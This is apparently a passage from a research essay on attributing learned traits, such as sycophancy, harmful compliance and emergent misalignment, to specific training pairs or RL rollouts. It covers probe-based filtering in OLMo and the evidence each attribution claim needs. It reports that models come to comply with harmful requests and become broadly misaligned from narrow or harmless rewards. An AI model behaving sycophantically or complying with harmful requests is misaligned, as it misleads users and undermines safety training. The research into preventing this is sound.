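The filter came from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used it successfully on a different trait. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if the user added an instruction such as a word limit. For 150 such requests, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the model's average internal activations for the old refusal from those for the new harmful answer, then averaged the differences to form a probe. They also computed the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched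 the probe's direction.

They then changed the training data, repeated DPO and measured harmful answers to 120 separate prompts.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The first two results are good evidence that the highly ranked pairs were an important cause. In the top examples, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The third result isn't directly comparable, because it probably came from removing far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, more than a third of the pairs would have involved at least one of the four.

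Both experiments trained on a fixed dataset of responses written by other models, rather than using reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts. The mechanism that Blank and colleagues found has no direct counterpart in GRPO, because the same policy writes every response in a group and there are no two teachers to tell apart. But a reward can still favour a style that is slightly more common among sycophantic responses, and that bias could affect training across millions of rollouts.

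For a trait built up over a whole run, totals over large groups of rollouts are more informative than individual scores. Suppose a million rollouts each raise the target by 1 unit, and every score has an independent error of about 100 units. Each score is mostly noise, but the total is a million units with an error of about 100,000. One could then compare totals by prompt source, subject or reward component. This works only if the errors are independent. If the formula assumes the wrong optimizer, or the scores partly measure fluency, the errors may have the same sign in every rollout and so fail to cancel.

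### Traits that were there before reinforcement learning

The sum over rounds covers only changes from $f(\theta_0)$, so it can't show where that starting value came from. After DPO, OLMo-3-7B had another stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check, and its sycophancy rate stayed about the same. Scores for that stage, with sycophancy as the target, should therefore add up to roughly zero, although many individual rollouts could have large scores that cancel. Anyone who read only the highest-scoring rollouts would find plausible causes of sycophancy, even though this stage didn't increase it.

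Training can also bring out a trait the model already has, almost regardless of the examples. In their supervised experiments, Rosser and Lee trained a model on coding problems alone, and it still showed most of the assistant habits they were studying, including presenting both sides of an issue. When they deleted all bold formatting from the training data, the model used bold in just as many answers. They suspect the model had already learned several kinds of assistant character, and that almost any chat data would bring them out. Refusing harmful requests was an exception, since it didn't increase with coding problems alone but did when they added the examples their attribution methods had linked to refusal.

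Reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts seems to depend especially on what the model can already do, since it can only reward responses the model produces. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of data. Reinforcement learning then amplified one of the response styles in the mixture and suppressed the others. Which style it amplified depended on the model's size.

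The mix of prompts can matter as much as any rollout. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained small models, which could reason in two styles, on a mix of two problem types. The share of answers in the "forward" style closely matched the share of problems that suited it. If a style becomes more common in such a run, every rollout that used it may have a positive score, but the simplest explanation for the increase is that the training set contained more problems suited to that style.

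These distinctions probably matter most for emergent misalignment, in which a model learns something narrow, such as giving bad financial advice, and then misbehaves in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it in reasoning models through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Models that had been through safety training became substantially less misaligned than models trained only to be helpful. That difference comes from the starting policies, so scores within either run can't explain it.

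Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying version in *Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards*. According to Nautiyal, GRPO needed a supervised warm-up of about 100 examples to learn the behaviour, much as it did for the habit Nautiyal planted. This experiment is closer to local attribution than either DPO experiment because the model learns from its own rollouts.

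If the reward is harmless, the responsible rollouts may look harmless too, and searching them for misaligned text may find nothing. Local scores could in principle do better, since they compare gradients whether or not a rollout shows the trait. But they would cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the warm-up before it. If the trait depends on both the warm-up and the later rewards, removing either could eliminate most of it, so there is no meaningful way to assign each a percentage of the trait.

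### What evidence each claim needs

Hu and colleagues write that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", so a high local score can accompany either a large effect on the finished model or none, as the two worked cases show. The table lists some claims people might make about a trait and the evidence each needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The trait rose mainly between rounds 10 and 20 | The same target, measured at the saved checkpoints |
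| In round 12, these rollouts pushed the trait up | Local scores that have passed deletion tests within such rounds |
| Along this run, rollouts from coding prompts contributed most of the rise | Full local scores from every round, with one fixed target and a stated scale |
| Without these rollouts, round 12 would have raised the trait less | A repeat of round 12 without them |
| These rollouts were still raising the trait three rounds later | A multi-round estimate, checked against some reruns with fresh sampling |
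| Without these rollouts, the finished model wouldn't have the trait | Removal, then retraining to the end of the run with fresh sampling |
| A different reward would have prevented the trait | Training with that reward |
| Reinforcement learning created the trait | Measurements before and after that stage, with enough samples to detect a rare trait |

Local scores alone can support the second and third claims. The third describes the path training took, so it doesn't predict what removing the coding prompts would do.

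Multi-round estimates are a useful middle option between analyzing a single update and retraining completely, but their errors accumulate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* derives a formula that predicts the size of this error from the original run alone. In supervised experiments, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors. An estimate that keeps the later buffers fixed also misses the sampling effect.

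Retraining gives the most direct answer about the finished model, but it needs many runs. The experimenter can start from the saved parameters of the round that contained the rollouts, since nothing before that point changes. The final rate of Nautiyal's planted habit had a standard deviation of 30 points between runs with identical settings. With that much variation, distinguishing a 24-point effect from zero at two standard errors takes about 13 runs with the rollouts and 13 without. A one-point effect would take about 7,200 of each. Removing large groups of rollouts is therefore more practical, with the removal of random groups of the same size as a control.

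Removing rollouts from past rounds also doesn't stop the policy from producing similar ones later. To prevent the trait, the experimenter should apply the filter in every round of the rerun or correct the reward.
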